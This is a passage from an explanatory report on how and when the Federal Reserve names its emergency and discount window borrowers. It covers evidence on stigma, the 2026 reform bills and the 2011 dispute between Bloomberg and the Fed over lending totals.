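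That reading is plausible, but the effect of disclosure is hard to separate from the end of the crisis, when banks had less need to borrow. Kleymenova tries to allow for this by comparing banks that were equally likely to borrow in 2011. But regulators were also preparing international rules that would require banks to hold more cash and easily sold securities, and banks that had run short in 2008 had the most reason to get ready. Banks had also known since July 2010 that the Fed would name future borrowers after about two years, so it is not obvious why they would have waited until the following April to try to avoid being named, though the release may have made that prospect feel more real.

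If Kleymenova is right, banks may avoid a lender because they expect others to react badly, even when the reaction turns out to be mild. More caution isn't necessarily bad, since a bank that keeps more cash is less likely to need rescuing. But a bank that refuses to borrow when it runs short could endanger itself and its creditors.

### Prompt naming in 2020

When the Covid-19 pandemic struck in March 2020, the Fed opened several section 13(3) facilities and chose two timetables for naming their users. On 23 April it promised to report at least every 30 days on the facilities that used money from the CARES Act, the relief law Congress had passed in March. The reports would give participants' names, the amounts they borrowed and the interest rates they paid. The CARES Act facilities bought company bonds, lent to states and cities, supported loans to medium-sized businesses and revived the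 market for securities backed by consumer and business loans.

The Fed published totals but withheld borrowers' names for the facilities that supported short-term funding markets without CARES Act money. These included a new Primary Dealer Credit Facility and programmes for money market funds and short-term company debt. All three closed on 31 March 2021, and the Dodd-Frank Act required the Fed to release the names a year later, about two years after the earliest borrowers took their loans.

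Formally, the Fed divided the two groups by whose money was at risk. Congress had put up taxpayers' money to absorb losses in the first group, which strengthened the public's claim to know who received it. The division also roughly separated borrowers that could suffer a run from those that could not. A securities dealer that borrows overnight can lose its funding by the next morning, whereas a state government or a manufacturer has no depositors who can suddenly demand their money.

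The Fed named the borrowers in one programme, the Paycheck Protection Program Liquidity Facility, in its regular reports while the facility was still open. The facility lent to banks and other lenders that were making government-guaranteed loans to small businesses. No run on these lenders followed. A bank used the facility because it had made many relief loans, so its name on the list suggested that it had been busy lending. Creditors also had little reason to worry about the loans it pledged, because the government guaranteed them.

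The bond-buying programme avoided the problem in another way, because companies did not have to apply. The Fed bought bonds according to an index of nearly 800 companies that met its criteria, so being named did not show that a company was short of cash.

Some of the other programmes that named their borrowers were little used. Only two borrowers, the state of Illinois and New York's Metropolitan Transportation Authority, used the facility for states and cities, which could have lent up to $500 billion. The Main Street programme for medium-sized businesses supported about $17.5 billion of loans out of a possible $600 billion. The terms of the loans are a simpler explanation than fear of being named, though that fear may have kept some borrowers away. The Fed charged states and cities more than most of them had to pay in the market once the market recovered, and many businesses found the Main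 Street conditions unattractive.

The Fed kept the two-year delay for discount window loans, but eight of the largest American banks announced in March 2020 that they were borrowing from the window, hoping to make such borrowing respectable. Use of the window has increased since then, though Armantier, Cipriani and Sarkar (2024) still find strong evidence of stigma, especially among smaller banks.

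### How long should the delay be?

The cases cover delays from a few hours to almost four years, but other conditions changed along with the delay.

| Case | Time from loan to naming | Was the panic over? | Protection for depositors | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northern Rock, 2007 | Almost none | No | Partial | A run |
| First RFC list, 1932 | 22 to 32 days | No | No federal insurance | Lost deposits, few new applicants |
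| CARES Act facilities, 2020 | Weeks | Largely | Most borrowers had no depositors | No known runs |
| Term Auction Facility, December 2010 | 9 months to 3 years | Yes | Insured up to $250,000 | Higher bond costs |
| Discount window, March 2011 | 13 to 44 months | Yes | Insured up to $250,000 | Shares rose slightly, bond costs fell |

In the two cases with clear harm, borrowers were named promptly, while the panic continued and depositors could lose money. In the two cases with the longest delays, the panic had ended before the names came out and most depositors were insured, so the difference can't be attributed to delay alone. If the Fed had named its borrowers in October 2008, insured depositors might have kept their money in the banks while money market funds and other large lenders withdrew theirs.

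The RFC's later lists come closest to a test of delay alone, since they mixed recent loans with loans up to a year old. Vossmeyer tried treating particular lists separately, but treating all the named banks as one group fitted the data better. This result gives no sign that disclosing the older loans did less harm, but it doesn't directly compare old and new loans, and every list appeared before the banking crisis ended.

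No case shows what happens when a lender names banks three or six months after a loan while a panic continues, and none compares a one-year delay with a two-year delay. The evidence supports waiting until borrowers have repaid and creditors have calmed down. That could take two months or three years, so setting a fixed date means guessing how long it will take.

A bad signal can also last long after the emergency. After the bank holiday of 1933, the government reopened banks in stages, and the public took a late reopening as a sign of weakness. Jaremski, Richardson and Vossmeyer (2023), in *Signals and Stigmas from Banking Interventions*, find that deposits grew more slowly at banks that reopened even a few days or weeks late than at comparable or weaker banks that reopened quickly, and that this stigma lasted a decade. Those banks were marked as weak during the crisis, when depositors were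 choosing where to put their money. A bank named two years later has had time to keep its depositors and show that it can survive, which may be why the releases of 2010 and 2011 did so little visible damage.

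## Has the two-year delay kept names secret and reduced stigma?

The Fed has kept to its timetable for naming discount window borrowers, but some names have come out early. First Republic, the largest borrower of 2023, disclosed its own loans within weeks. Stigma has also persisted. Between 2014 and 2024, some banks paid other lenders more than the Fed would have charged. Nobody has shown whether the prospect of publication after two years adds to banks' reluctance to borrow from the Fed, because researchers cannot separate its effect from that of banks' other reasons for avoiding the Fed.

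### How a weekly statement can reveal a borrower

The Federal Reserve Act requires the Fed to publish its balance sheet every week, with a statement for each of the twelve Reserve Banks. A bank normally borrows from the Reserve Bank in the district where it is headquartered, so a large loan raises that Reserve Bank's total. In many districts only a few banks are big enough to borrow billions of dollars.

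Steven Kelly, who studies financial crises at Yale University, explained in a 2024 podcast interview how district lending data can expose a borrower (Macro Musings, *Steven Kelly on the Financial Stability Implications of the Discount Window*). If lending in the Cleveland district suddenly rises by $10 billion, traders will suspect PNC, a large bank there, because few others in the district could have borrowed so much. Kelly recalls PNC's chief executive complaining that "the second we borrow, it will show up in that data".

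Until 2020, anyone could see the increase in loans because each Reserve Bank's statement listed them on a separate line. At the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, the Fed combined that line with the Reserve Bank's much larger share of the Fed's securities. The Fed said the change supported its goal of "encouraging depository institutions to use the discount window", as quoted by Truth in Accounting, a non-profit that follows government finances.

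Kelly argues that a determined reader can still find the loans by subtraction, and describes the answer as "a few Excel cells away". Suppose the Cleveland Reserve Bank holds 5 percent of the Fed's securities, and its combined line stands at $400 billion with no loans outstanding. The Fed publishes its total securities holdings, which fall by $20 billion over the next week. Cleveland's share of the fall is $1 billion, so its combined line should drop to $399 billion. If the line rises to $409 billion instead, Cleveland has probably lent $10 billion.

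The calculation is harder when the Fed is buying large amounts of securities, because the reader must estimate how it divided the purchases among the Reserve Banks. In March 2023 it was not buying, and the Wall Street Journal published a chart of the increases by district in the week Silicon Valley Bank failed. The jumps were in San Francisco and New York, where it was already widely known which banks were in trouble. Kelly thinks a similar jump in Cleveland or Dallas could have set off or worsened a run on PNC or Charles Schwab.

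On this view, Congress promised borrowers about two years of secrecy, but a large regional bank may get only a week or so. Kelly proposes merging the regional figures further. The Federal Reserve's (2026) list of changes to its weekly statement shows no such change between July 2021 and July 2026.

### Do investors act on these clues?

Banks seem to fear that investors can identify borrowers before their names are published. *Discount Window Stigma during the 2007-2008 Financial Crisis* (Armantier, Ghysels and colleagues, 2011) found stigma more often among banks outside the New York district, where there are fewer other large banks that could be the borrower. *Where Collateral Sleeps* (Gorton, Ross and Ross, 2024) used confidential data on the largest banks and found that the bigger a bank's share of its district's assets, the less collateral it had pledged to the Fed in advance.

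The fear of stigma may be exaggerated. Beyhaghi and Gerlach (2023), in *Adverse Selection in Central Bank Lending*, studied all 42,726 loans that the Fed made to sound institutions through the discount window from 2003 to 2019. On average, the share prices of publicly traded borrowers did not fall after a loan. During the financial crisis they rose about 1 percent over three days. Beyhaghi and Gerlach suggest that investors, who could not see the loan, saw that the bank was paying what it owed.

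They then looked at how share prices responded when the weekly statement showed an unusual rise in lending in one district. The share price of the average bank there did not react, and neither did those of the district's largest banks, even in districts with only a few exceptionally large ones. Throughout this period the statements still had a separate line for loans, so such a rise was easier to spot than it is now.

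These averages are weaker evidence about the case that worries Kelly, in which a large regional bank borrows billions of dollars during a panic. Such borrowing is rare, so even 17 years of data may contain few examples. Share prices also do not show whether large depositors or overnight lenders left.

Names can leak without anyone working them out from published figures. Armantier, Ghysels and colleagues note that the Financial Times identified Deutsche Bank as a discount window borrower on 20 August 2007, one business day after the loan. A rule about what the Fed publishes cannot stop a source from talking to a reporter.

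### What banks disclose about themselves

Most discount window loans last only a night or a few days, and a bank's quarterly balance sheet shows a loan only if it is still outstanding on the last day of the quarter. Armantier, Cipriani and Sarkar (2024), in *Discount Window Stigma After the Global Financial Crisis*, recount that on 24 April 2023, a week before it failed, First Republic disclosed that it had still owed $63.5 billion at the discount window at the end of March.

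Three days after First Republic failed, a Federal Reserve notice about the weekly statement named the bank as a borrower from both the discount window and the Bank Term Funding Program. Later in 2023, a government inspector general reported the bank's $109 billion loan from that March, the largest overnight loan the Fed is known to have made to one bank. So when the Fed released the loan data in March 2025, it revealed little new about the most important borrower. Depositors had been leaving First Republic for weeks before the bank disclosed its loans, so the disclosure did not start the run, though it may have made recovery harder.

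Some banks also disclose that they have prepared to borrow. Since 1995, an average of 14 percent of the banks that Gorton and colleagues studied have reported in their annual filings that they had pledged collateral to the Fed. Many gave a single figure that also covered collateral at the Federal Home Loan Banks, which are government-sponsored lenders owned by their member banks. Banks borrow from these lenders routinely, so a combined figure makes a connection with the Fed less conspicuous.

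Gorton and colleagues find that markets react badly when a bank begins to disclose collateral at the Fed, even if it has borrowed nothing, an effect they call "pre-positioning stigma". Despite this penalty, the banks that disclose tend to be riskier than those that don't. They argue that pledged collateral works like insurance against a run, so a bank whose creditors are already nervous gains the most from disclosing it.

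This also makes the market's reaction harder to interpret. Investors may have disliked the growing risk that led the bank to advertise its insurance, rather than the news about the collateral. The two-year delay doesn't protect the bank in either case, because it applies to the Fed's publication of loans, not to what a bank tells its shareholders.

### How economists measure stigma

Armantier, Cipriani and Sarkar define a bank's stigma as the largest premium over the Fed's discount window rate that it would pay another lender. Nobody can observe that maximum, so they separate it from realized stigma, the premium the bank actually pays. Suppose the Fed charges 5.5 percent and a bank would pay up to 5.8 percent elsewhere. Its stigma is 30 basis points, or 0.3 percentage points. If it finds a loan at 5.6 percent, its realized stigma is 10 basis points. If it finds one at 5.4 percent, it has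 no realized stigma, although it is just as reluctant to use the discount window.

Realized stigma is thus a minimum estimate. It can also rise when other lenders start charging a bank more, even if the bank's attitude hasn't changed. The volume of discount window loans is an even worse guide, since a bank may stay away because it doesn't need money. Both measures can rise together if market rates climb above the discount window rate, because banks without stigma then borrow from the Fed while the others pay the market rate.

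The best comparison is between the Term Auction Facility and the discount window, because the Fed lent on nearly the same terms at both. Every winning bidder paid the lowest winning rate. If the discount window rate was 3.5 percent, a bank that bid 3.5 percent would either win and pay no more than that, or lose and borrow at 3.5 percent from the discount window. Bidding 3.9 percent might cost the bank more and had no benefit unless it wanted to avoid the discount window.

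Armantier, Ghysels and colleagues used such bids to estimate an average premium of 44 basis points between December 2007 and September 2008. Comparisons with two private markets gave 42 and 46 basis points. After Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, the average premium rose to 126 basis points.

At the time, the Fed had no plan to ever publish borrowers' names, so severe stigma can exist without a delayed-disclosure rule. Much of that stigma probably came from borrowers' fear of being identified within days.

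### Stigma between 2014 and 2024

For later years, Armantier, Cipriani and Sarkar (revised March 2026) study the federal funds market, where banks borrow without collateral, usually overnight, from one another and from a few other institutions. Since April 2014, all but the smallest banks have had to report the rate and amount of each of these loans to the Fed. Earlier researchers had to guess them from payment records. The table shows the share of federal funds that banks borrowed at rates above the discount window's, and the average premium they paid on those loans. In the table, small banks are American banks with less than $50 billion in assets.

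| Period | Small banks' share | All banks' share | Average premium, all banks |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2014 to 10 March 2020 | 0.1% | 0.0% | 22.5 basis points |
| 16 and 17 September 2019 | 13.1% | 9.7% | 42.6 basis points |
| 11 to 31 March 2020 | 43.1% | 28.1% | 6.0 basis points |
| April 2020 to June 2022 | 1.1% | 0.1% | 15.2 basis points |
| July 2022 to 8 March 2023 | 27.2% | 2.1% | 10.0 basis points |
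| 9 March to 31 May 2023 | 34.8% | 1.7% | 21.7 basis points |
| June 2023 to 1 July 2024 | 48.6% | 1.6% | 12.9 basis points |

Before the pandemic, banks almost never paid more than the discount window rate to borrow elsewhere. The exception was two days in September 2019, when cash ran short in the market for overnight loans against securities. Discount window lending averaged only $169 million on those days, while banks borrowed about $5 billion a day in the federal funds market at rates above the discount window rate.

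In March 2020 the Fed tried to make the discount window more attractive. On 15 March it cut the rate by 1.5 percentage points, and two days later the eight largest American banks publicly said they were borrowing. On 20 March American banks still borrowed 83 percent of their federal funds at rates above the discount window's, though the eight large banks borrowed none at such rates. Their example may have helped later, but it did not quickly persuade the others. Armantier, Ghysels and colleagues had also found no sign in the 2007-2008 data that a bank's stigma fell after more of its peers borrowed.

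In the next episode, banks began paying more than the discount window rate in mid-2022, eight months before Silicon Valley Bank failed, and small banks were doing so even more often a year after the panic. Armantier, Cipriani and Sarkar find this puzzling, because in calm markets a sound bank should be able to borrow for less than the Fed charges. Many banks paid the premium repeatedly. A bank that had paid it in one month was about 37 percentage points more likely to pay it on a given day in the next month.

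The cost in dollars was small. In the year after the panic, small banks borrowed an average of $1.3 billion a day at a premium of about 13 basis points, which comes to about $1.7 million in excess interest for the year. Armantier, Cipriani and Sarkar put the figure at nearly $500 million, but they seem to have counted a full year's interest on each day's loan. The same correction would reduce their ten-year total for all banks from $1.6 billion to about $4 million.

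The earlier study appears to contain a similar error. It puts the extra interest at $172 million an auction, but 44 basis points on $150 billion, the largest amount the Fed ever auctioned, comes to about $51 million over 28 days. The errors do not affect the measured premiums, which are the evidence for stigma. But the corrected figures suggest that stigma costs banks little in ordinary times, so the case for worrying about it depends on what happens when a bank needs a loan to survive.

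The study also raises doubts about whether borrowing from the Fed is a sign of weakness. Between 2014 and 2024, 0.4 percent of discount window borrowers failed, compared with 0.7 percent of all banks in the sample and 2.4 percent of those that had paid a premium in the federal funds market. But Beyhaghi and Gerlach find that borrowers between 2003 and 2019 defaulted about three times as often as other banks with similar published accounts. Their period includes the financial crisis, and comparing banks that looked alike to outsiders is closer to the judgement a creditor has to make. It therefore remains unclear how much a creditor should worry on seeing a bank named as a borrower.

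### Could the terms of the loans explain the premium?

Scott argues that banks may pay more in the federal funds market for reasons other than stigma. Discount window loans require collateral, unlike federal funds loans, so a bank that wants to keep its securities free for another use might reasonably pay a little extra to borrow without pledging them. Scott adds that the evidence comes from a narrow group of transactions, since banks took only 1.6 percent of their federal funds at rates above the Fed's in the year after the panic.

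Armantier, Cipriani and Sarkar reply that much of the collateral at the discount window has few other uses. In 2023, about two-thirds of the collateral behind discount window loans was hard-to-sell assets, such as consumer and business loans, which private lenders usually refuse. Many banks had also already pledged the collateral. During the 2023 panic, a bank that borrowed elsewhere at more than the discount window rate could on average have obtained 76 percent of that money from the Fed, using collateral it had in place that day.

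This weakens Scott's objection but does not remove it. A bank that expects a worse week ahead may want to save its borrowing capacity at the Fed and use the federal funds market while it still can. But Armantier, Cipriani and Sarkar also find rates above the discount window rate in markets where lenders take collateral, though somewhat less often.

Loans from the financial crisis can be compared more closely. Beyhaghi and Gerlach identify 13 banks that paid more to borrow elsewhere when the discount window would have lent them the same amount on the same day for the same term. The auction bids also allow a comparison of nearly identical loans. The evidence that best answers Scott's objection therefore dates from before Congress introduced the two-year rule, and the later evidence is more open to that objection.

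Scott also doubts that the Federal Home Loan Banks' popularity proves stigma. They had about $463 billion in loans outstanding in early 2026, compared with $5.2 billion at the discount window that August. But they usually charge less than the Fed and may lend more against the same collateral. Kelly notes that they can also lend for up to 30 years, while the discount window's limit is four months.

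Scott's main concern is whether stigma makes banks fail. Discount window lending rose from $4.6 billion on 9 March 2023 to $152 billion on 15 March, which suggests that desperate banks borrow despite the stigma. But First Republic's borrowing accounts for much of that rise. On an average day between 9 March and the end of May, 63 institutions owed money at the discount window, fewer than the 89 in March 2020. The surge is good evidence that stigma doesn't stop a bank on the edge of failure from borrowing, but it is little evidence of how stigma affects banks that could have borrowed sooner.

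Scott calls for a new study to determine whether stigma deters borrowing before or during a crisis, and whether that makes the financial system less stable. No published estimate yet answers the second question.

### Two confidential programmes in March 2023

During the 2023 panic, banks could borrow from the discount window or the new Bank Term Funding Program, and the Fed kept the names of borrowers from both confidential for about two years. *Does the Stock Market Stigmatize Banks that Borrow from the Fed?* (Fischl-Lanzoni, Hiti and Sarkar, 2026) compares how investors viewed banks after they borrowed from each.

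According to EconoTimes' *New York Fed study finds bank borrowing stigma differs by facility* (2026), 33 banks in the sample first borrowed from the discount window between 8 and 31 March and 34 from the new programme, including ten that used both. The researchers compared them with 207 banks that used neither, measuring how closely each bank's shares moved with portfolios that reflected four weaknesses: uninsured deposits, unrealised losses on securities, low cash and low capital. If a bank's shares start to fall whenever the shares of banks with many uninsured deposits fall, investors have probably begun to see it as one of them.

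Between four and seven trading days after a bank's first discount window loan, its shares became more sensitive to the risks of uninsured deposits and low capital. The researchers detected no such change for banks that used only the new programme. But the difference between the two groups was not statistically decisive, so the second group's shares may have reacted similarly, with the study too small to detect it.

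The finding is also new. *Calming the Panic* (Liberty Street Economics, 2025), by the same three researchers, concluded that discount window loans "did not affect investor risk perceptions". It found that the new programme calmed investors mostly when the Fed announced it, before any bank had borrowed. In the two weeks after the announcement, shares in troubled banks with large losses on eligible securities rose over 8 percent more than shares in banks likely to benefit less. The two results concern the same episode and were published little more than a year apart, so the newer one needs confirmation.

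If investors did react differently, the publication date cannot explain why, because the Fed was due to name March 2023 borrowers from the discount window and the new programme within three weeks of each other, in March 2025. The new programme's more generous terms, which usually included a lower interest rate, are a likelier reason. Investors would see a bank's use of the discount window instead as a bad sign, because the bank might have run out of securities eligible for the new programme.

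It is also unclear how investors would have known which programme a bank had used. The weekly statement gave national totals for each programme, and traders may have guessed some names from the regional figures. They may equally have reacted to the troubles that made a bank borrow, without knowing about the loan. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate these two explanations.

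### Laboratory tests of possible cures

In a laboratory, researchers can change one rule at a time, which no central bank has done during a real panic. In *Can Discount Window Stigma Be Cured?*, Armantier and Holt (2024) ran a game in which half the participants played banks and half played investors. A bank that ran short of cash could borrow cheaply from a discount window or pay more to a private lender. Each investor then decided whether to fund a bank, knowing only whether it had been detected borrowing from the window. Insolvent banks always ran short, while solvent banks did only sometimes, so investors had a reason to refuse to fund a bank that had been detected.

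In a 2020 experiment, Armantier and Holt found that making loans harder to detect did not prevent stigma. Forcing randomly chosen banks to borrow did, because a bank detected borrowing might then be a healthy one that had no choice.

The 2024 experiments tested whether a cure works after stigma has taken hold. Each began with 15 rounds designed to make banks avoid the discount window, followed by 15 rounds under a new rule. In theory, every bank that ran short should then have returned. In practice, many stayed away:

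| New rule | Share of banks borrowing in the last three rounds |
|---|---|
| Random compulsory borrowing | At most 50% |
| Random compulsory borrowing, twice as often | Higher, but short of a full cure |
| Free loans | Less than 70% |

The share was over 75 percent when Armantier and Holt used random compulsory borrowing from the start, before any stigma had formed. Even when loans were free and a bank in the game could only gain by borrowing, some banks did not return. Some stigma therefore seems to persist out of habit after its original cause has gone. Before 2003, the Fed expected banks to try every other lender before using the discount window. Bankers learned to avoid it, and some may still do so.

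In the experimental game, investors detect a bank's borrowing in the same round or never, so the experiments cannot show whether two years of secrecy work better than one. They do suggest that stronger secrecy alone might reduce stigma less than its supporters expect, particularly if banks have avoided the discount window for decades.

### Does naming borrowers after two years deter them?

Several former Fed officials think stigma may have grown because the Fed now names borrowers, even after a long delay. Armantier, Cipriani and Sarkar attribute this argument to Ben Bernanke and Bill Nelson, a former Fed economist now at a banking trade group. Fischer, who warned that the 2010 law might worsen stigma, was also concerned that banks feared being called "bailout recipients", as critics had called borrowers in the financial crisis.

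That label could hurt a bank in a way the usual theory of bank runs leaves out. Depositors may learn nothing about a bank's present health from a two-year-old loan, but its disclosure may still embarrass the bank's managers before customers, shareholders or Congress. A longer delay would do little to prevent this if people still remember the crisis. Sound banks would also fear the embarrassment, and they can easily avoid the risk by borrowing elsewhere.

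Publication could reduce stigma if, as Beyhaghi and Gerlach believe, stigma persists partly because banks cannot see what happened to other borrowers. Borrowing might seem less dangerous to a banker who knew that thousands of loans had not lowered share prices or brought harsher treatment from supervisors. Beyhaghi and Gerlach compare banks that alternate between Fed examiners, who can see discount window loans, and state examiners, who normally cannot. They find that the Fed's examiners were no more likely to downgrade a bank after it borrowed.

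Since 2012, anyone has been able to check at least part of this in the published records. Yet banks were still paying to avoid the discount window in 2024. Either few bankers have learned from the data, or those who have are still afraid to borrow there.

The studies cannot show how the two-year delay affected stigma, because Congress changed the rule for every American bank on the same day, leaving no similar group under permanent secrecy for comparison. The 2007-2008 study covers only bids made before the two-year rule, and the 2014-2024 study covers only loans made under it. The average premium was 44 basis points in the earlier period and about 13 in the year after the 2023 panic. This difference does not show that delayed naming reduced stigma, because the earlier figure is for month-long loans in the worst crisis for decades and the later one is for overnight loans in a fairly calm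 market.

Beyhaghi and Gerlach reach similar results when they exclude data from 2010 onwards. But this check covers investors' reaction to loans that banks took, so it leaves out banks that did not borrow because they disliked the prospect of being named later.

Comparisons between lenders have the same weakness. The Federal Home Loan Banks disclose much less about their borrowers than the Fed does, and banks borrow far more from them, but this may be because their loans are cheaper and longer. Banks that borrowed from the Bank Term Funding Program in January 2024 faced publication about a year sooner than discount window borrowers, yet many still used it because the loans were cheap. Cheap loans can evidently attract banks despite earlier publication, at least when the programme has a good reputation.

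The quarterly timetable might allow a better test. Researchers could look for banks that put off borrowing at the end of a quarter to gain almost three more months of secrecy. But a bank might instead wait because a loan outstanding on the last day of a quarter appears in its own accounts. Three more months may also matter little to a bank that already has two years of secrecy.

### What would the changes of 2026 do about disclosure?

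The American proposals of 2026 would do more to make the discount window easier to use than to change what the public learns about its borrowers. The House passed the *Bringing the Discount Window into the 21st Century Act* (2026) on 9 February, and the bill went to the Senate banking committee two days later. It would require the Fed to review the window within 240 days of enactment, covering its technology, opening hours and stigma, and then to write a plan to fix any problems.

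The bill would not change the two-year delay or the weekly statement. The Fed could still merge the regional figures further as part of its plan. It would have to report to Congress every year until it had carried out the plan, but it could use a confidential annex for information that might endanger a bank.

Senators Mark Warner and John Kennedy introduced the *Discount Window Preparedness Act* (2026) on 20 May. According to a summary from Kennedy's office, *Kennedy, Warner introduce bipartisan legislation to modernize the Federal Reserve Discount Window* (2026), the bill would make banks with at least $10 billion in assets take test loans. Regulators judging whether a bank has enough ready cash would also have to give weight to its ability to use the discount window. The summary lists no change to disclosure.

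The Fed has meanwhile made borrowing more convenient. In *Fed's discount window supports market liquidity, Jefferson says*, Saphir (2026) reports that banks now request 60 percent of discount window loans through an online portal instead of by telephone. Philip Jefferson, the Fed's vice chair, said in September that such improvements reduce frictions that may make healthy banks hesitate to borrow. Saphir mentions no new protection for borrowers' names.

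Compulsory test loans come closest to the remedy that worked in the laboratory, because they would put many healthy banks on the list that the Fed publishes two years later. But investors in the experiment could not tell compulsory loans from voluntary ones, whereas the Fed publishes the size of each loan. Banks usually keep test loans small, so a reader could easily tell a $100,000 test from a $10 billion rescue. At least some of the tests would have to resemble real borrowing to make the list less revealing.

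## Can disclosure that comes years later hold the lender to account?

Publishing borrowers' names years later has made central bankers explain individual loans and has given outsiders the data to test those explanations. But it has come too late for people who had to decide sooner, such as legislators writing banking laws and shareholders voting on a takeover. Lending records are also easy to misread, as a dispute between Bloomberg and the Fed showed in 2011.

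### What Bloomberg found in the records

Bloomberg's reporters went through 29,000 pages of Fed documents and records of more than 21,000 transactions, according to ABC News' *Fed Loaned Banks Trillions in Bailout, Bloomberg Reports* (2011). They published their first bank-by-bank figures in August 2011. Morgan Stanley was the largest borrower, at up to $107 billion, according to Marshall-Genzer's *Federal Reserve made billions in secret loans* (2011). Citigroup borrowed $99.5 billion on its peak day, more than twice the $45 billion it received from the government's $700 billion bank rescue fund.

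Bloomberg published a longer article that November. Khan (2012), in *Did the Fed’s Emergency Lending Prop Up “Too Big to Fail”?*, sets out its three main totals:

- $1.2 trillion in Fed loans to banks on 5 December 2008, the day they needed most
- $7.77 trillion that the Fed had lent, spent or committed to the rescue by March 2009
- $13 billion that banks earned, by Bloomberg's estimate, from borrowing at below-market rates

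### Committed, outstanding and cumulative loans

The $7.77 trillion is a sum of loans, guarantees and lending limits, as ABA Journal's *Bloomberg* explains. A lending limit is the most a programme may lend, whether or not anyone borrows.

Suppose a central bank opens a programme with a limit of $5 billion. One bank borrows $1 billion overnight and renews the loan every day for 30 days, and nobody else borrows. An honest reporter could describe the programme with any of these totals:

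| Way of counting | Total | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Committed | $5 billion | The most the programme could have lent |
| Outstanding | $1 billion | The most the central bank had at risk on any day |
| Cumulative | $30 billion | All 30 loans added together |

The cumulative total shows how heavily a bank relied on the programme, but it greatly exaggerates the money at stake. If the loan's interest rate was 1 percentage point below the market rate, the bank saved about $822,000 over the 30 days. Calculating a full year's saving of 1 percent on the cumulative $30 billion would give $300 million, which is 365 times too much.

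On 6 December 2011, Bernanke wrote to the four senior legislators who oversee the Fed. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Bernanke criticizes news reports on Fed’s emergency lending* (2011), he complained of "egregious errors" in recent articles. In an accompanying memo, whose text ForexLive published, Fed staff called the $7.77 trillion figure, and others' estimates of $16 trillion and $24 trillion, "wildly inaccurate". They put the peak of credit outstanding at about $1.5 trillion, in December 2008.

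The staff suggested that some reporters had counted renewed loans more than once. They wrote that a family who refinances a $200,000 mortgage has not borrowed $400,000. They also thought that reporters had counted lending limits as loans. The Fed had authorised $200 billion for the Term Asset-Backed Securities Loan Facility, for example, but never lent more than $70 billion through it.

Counting limits is the better explanation for the $7.77 trillion, since Bloomberg openly included sums that the Fed had only committed. The figure is a reasonable measure of how much support the Fed was prepared to give, but a bad measure of what it lent. ABC News nevertheless reported that the loans themselves "totaled $7.77 trillion", more than five times the peak. The World's *Bloomberg uncovers details previously secret Federal Reserve bank loan program* (2013) described the $1.2 trillion that banks owed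 on one day as a payout made that day. That balance is consistent with the Fed's $1.5 trillion, which also covers programmes for other borrowers.

### Did the banks receive a subsidy?

Bloomberg based the $13 billion on banks' net interest margins. A bank's margin is what it earns on its loans and investments minus what it pays for its funding, as a percentage of its assets. If a bank with a margin of 3 percent owes the Fed an average of $10 billion for a year, this method gives an income of $300 million.

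A subsidy is the amount the bank saved by borrowing from the Fed rather than the market. That income is different, because the bank might also have earned a margin on money borrowed elsewhere. The Fed's staff denied that there was a subsidy. In the second part of the memo, also on ForexLive, they wrote that most of the programmes charged "a penalty over normal market rates".

The word "normal" matters because market rates rise in a panic. Suppose the bank would pay 2 percent in a calm market and 5 percent in a panic, and the Fed charges it 2.5 percent. Over a year, the bank pays $50 million more on its $10 billion than it would in normal times, but $250 million less than other lenders would charge in the panic. *Update on Discount Window Lending* (2011), from the economics blog New Monetarism, also noted that the Fed's loans could carry a penalty and still be among the cheapest available.

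A researcher at the Levy Economics Institute (2024) used the released data to compare the Fed's rates with market rates, and found that most of the emergency programmes lent at or below market rates on average. This departs from Bagehot's rule that a central bank should charge a high rate in a crisis, but it does not prove that the Fed charged too little, because market rates in a panic partly reflect the fear that the lending is supposed to calm. Still, the loan data moved the argument from whether the Fed had favoured banks to the more useful question of which market rate was the right comparison.

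### What Congress knew

Bob Ivry, a Bloomberg reporter, told Khan that "Congress had no idea that these banks were having such trouble". At the time, legislators were debating whether to regulate the largest banks more tightly or break them up, while the banks' chief executives assured them that the banks were sound.

The Fed's staff replied that every programme had been public from the start and that Congress had received monthly reports. The reports gave the average daily borrowing of the five largest discount window borrowers as a group, then of the next five, and similar figures for the emergency programmes. A legislator could tell from them that some large banks were borrowing heavily, but not whether Citigroup was one of them. Barney Frank, who had chaired the House Financial Services Committee, described much the same position. Bloomberg quoted him in its reply to the Fed, reproduced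 in Naked Capitalism's *Bernanke Escalates Foodfight with Bloomberg* (2011), as saying, "We were aware emergency efforts were going on".

The timing supports Bloomberg's complaint. Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in July 2010, but the Fed didn't publish the names and amounts until that December, so legislators voted without knowing how much each bank had borrowed from the Fed. Nobody can say whether the act would have been tougher on large banks if legislators had seen the figures. Many of them already knew that the banks had needed government capital, which is a stronger sign of weakness than a loan.

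### The House hearing of June 2011

On 1 June 2011, Baxter and Alvarez answered questions about the released records from a House subcommittee chaired by Ron Paul, a longstanding critic of the Fed. Paul contrasted the Fed with the Securities and Exchange Commission, which makes companies tell investors about their troubles promptly. He argued that the market should also know when a bank may be in difficulty.

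Alvarez replied with the Fed's usual argument that the public might mistake a healthy borrower for a troubled one. He said a two-year delay gives the bank time to explain the loan and show that it is healthy. He accepted that publishing names and amounts helps the public check that the Fed is lending responsibly. When William Lacy Clay, the senior Democrat, asked whether greater openness had done any harm, Alvarez said the Fed would not know until it had seen how its programmes worked under the new rules.

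Much of the hearing dealt with questions that no one could have asked without records naming the borrowers. Paul said nearly a third of the loans had gone to foreign banks, which at one point had 88 percent of discount window lending. Baxter answered that the Federal Reserve Act requires the Fed to treat American branches of foreign banks like domestic banks, and that many of those branches are in New York. Paul still thought the share was out of proportion, but Congress now knew that the Act was the law to change if it agreed with him.

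While American forces were firing missiles at Libya, Walter Jones, a Republican from North Carolina, asked why the Fed had made 73 loans to Arab Banking Corporation, which Libya's central bank partly owned. Alvarez said that the bank was based in Bahrain and that the Libyans had bought a substantial part of it only after it had repaid the Fed. Publishing the bank's name had raised a suspicion, and an official who knew the details could answer it in public.

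The records also left room for suspicion. Paul complained that the Fed had blacked out 81 percent of a 327-page document, which mentioned loans to securities dealers at an interest rate of 0.01 percent. Alvarez said the Fed had removed material that the news organisations had not requested. He added that it had announced the programme in March 2008 and reported the transactions soon after they happened. The loans were therefore less secret than Paul had thought, but he had learned of them from a partly blacked-out document three years later. Jones doubted that the hearing would have happened without the journalists' investigations.

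### Britain's secret loans to RBS and HBOS

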